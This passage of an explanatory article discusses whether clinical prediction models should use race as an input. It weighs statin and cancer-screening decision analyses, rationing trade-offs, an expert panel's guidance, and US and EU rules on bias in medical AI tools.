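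Race changed the decision for only 2% to 5% of people, because most had a risk well above or well below the threshold. For example, a person whose estimated risk of cardiovascular disease rises from 15% to 18% should consider a statin either way.

The people whose decisions did change gained little, because their risks were close to the threshold. Someone with a cardiovascular risk of 8.5% gains 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01 from a statin, or one hundredth of the full benefit. The average gain was similar. In the table, about 200 people in 10,000 got a different decision about statins, and together they gained 2.0, or about 0.01 each. For the two cancers, the average gain per changed decision was smaller still.

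Some groups gained more than average. Black people gained most from using race in the cardiovascular model, Asian people in the breast cancer model and Hispanic people in the lung cancer model. But no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

The study probably overstates the value of race, because the researchers assumed that the models with race were accurate and did not train new models without it. New models might have made better use of the other inputs. The study could also understate the value of race, because the researchers assumed that treatment benefits everyone with the disease equally, and race could be worth more if some groups benefit more than others. Results were similar when they let the benefit vary with age.

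Across 50 million adults, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 would equal the full benefit of treating 10,000 people who need a statin, with no downside. Someone who thinks race inputs do serious social harm could reasonably consider that gain too small to justify them, while someone who doubts the harm would see no reason to give it up.

The version of UTICalc without race changed about a quarter of the catheter decisions, but the overall value of care stayed almost the same. Anderson and colleagues calculated this value by following each child through a decision tree, from the catheter to antibiotics to the final outcome. They conclude that researchers should judge fairness by what happens to patients as well as by the predictions.

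However, their values come from what a patient or insurer might pay, so a child's discomfort counts only as far as it affects that amount. It is also unclear whether the new version narrowed the racial gap in the value of care. They report that the gap shrank by 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A change about three times its standard deviation would normally be significant, but they give a p-value of 0.437.

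### When there is not enough for everyone

The gains can be larger when a treatment is scarce, because the cut-off then depends on supply. In their decision analysis, Coots and colleagues imagined that only the riskiest quarter of people, those with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, could have statins. Using race would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533. The increase is larger because race changes more of the decisions, and because a patient just above 12% gains 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.045 from a statin, more than four times the average gain in the earlier comparison.

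But rationing undermines the argument that extra information leaves nobody worse off. In this example, adding race to the model moves high-risk Black patients up the list and lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients down. Some of those who lose their place would also have benefited from a statin. The total benefit rises, but a patient who loses a place could object that race was part of the reason.

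Using age to ration care is also controversial. Older people will often have priority if doctors treat the highest-risk patients first, and younger people often will if doctors try to save the most years of life. A model can use age to predict accurately in either case, so we can't use its accuracy to decide which rule is fair.

### Guidance for developers

The most detailed guidance on race in prediction models comes from Ladin and colleagues (2024). Their panel of 14 experts agreed on 31 points over five rounds, with at least 75% support for each. For shared decisions, the panel accepts race as an input if its effect is statistically robust, matters clinically and adds something beyond other facts a doctor could find out. For rationing, the panel says that those responsible need an accurate model and also need to analyse who gains and loses, involve the people affected and provide a way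 to appeal.

The panel still generally opposed race as an input. It concluded that using race encourages racialised medicine, and that developers should use it only where leaving it out would harm people of colour. Developers should explain why they included race and record it the same way during training and use, preferably by asking patients. Clinicians or health systems should tell patients when a model uses race.

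The guidance leaves the hardest judgement open, because it sets no figure for how large an improvement has to be. A developer could argue for or against counting a gain of 2 per 10,000 as large enough. The guidance also isn't fully independent of the other work described here. Kent, Goel and Paulus all helped write it. Kent and Goel also helped write the decision analysis by Coots and colleagues, and Kent and Paulus helped write the 2020 paper.

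### Rules in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI models and paper flowcharts. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies (2025)*, a letter from the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that from May 2025 hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

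The rule doesn't ban any of these inputs. A hospital could keep using the old kidney equation, for example, but it would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure Black patients did not miss referrals or transplant listings as a result. The letter calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need less attention. It suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with the recorded race, sex or age. That test would not detect a model that infers these characteristics from an ECG.

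The letter's examples also include the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. The device does not use race as an input, but it can overestimate oxygen levels in patients of colour, so hospitals may need to train staff to check other signs of breathing trouble.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rule's other provisions remain in force, and the court did not strike down the section on decision tools.

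Then, in July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to *LeadingAge's HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the new rule also removed a provision that let funded programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving inadequately.

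The July change applies only to Title VI, so the duties for decision tools still stand. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and *Milbank Memorial Fund's The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* counts Section 1557 among the later laws built on the disparate-impact model. It is therefore unclear how strictly HHS will pursue a hospital whose model omits race but works worse for Black patients. A model that openly uses race may now carry more legal risk than one that omits race but has unequal results.

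The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the devices themselves. In January 2025 it issued non-binding draft guidance, *FDA's Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to *Hogan Lovells' AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias from the start and monitor devices after release. To show good performance across populations, a developer would almost certainly need separate results for different groups of patients.

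In 2026, the head of the FDA's device centre told MedTech Dive that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it on such patients. The centre was still working on the final guidance, which the FDA had put on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the priorities for 2027.

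### Rules in Europe

European law gives special protection to some personal data, including racial or ethnic origin and health data, as National Law Review notes. An ECG in a patient's record is therefore sensitive data, but age and sex alone are not. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 make it easier to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The earlier provision covered only developers of high-risk systems. According to *Lewis Silkin's The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today (2026)*, the new one covers developers and users of all AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed allowing such use whenever necessary, but legislators restored the stricter test of "strict necessity".

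This provision is close to the compromise of using race to audit a model but not to make predictions. A hospital could use patients' ethnicity to check whether an ECG model misses more disease in one group, but the provision doesn't authorise ethnicity as a routine input for diagnosis. Using it that way would need another legal basis under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

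To run the audit, developers must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, according to *Cuatrecasas' Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They must also limit reuse of the data, secure it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deletion protects patients but could make it harder to repeat the same test after the model's next update. *Orrick's EU AI Act Update (2026)* adds that the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

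The AI Act's broader duties for high-risk systems include requirements on data quality and bias. The amendments delay these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that existing EU safety laws cover. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a type of system already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.
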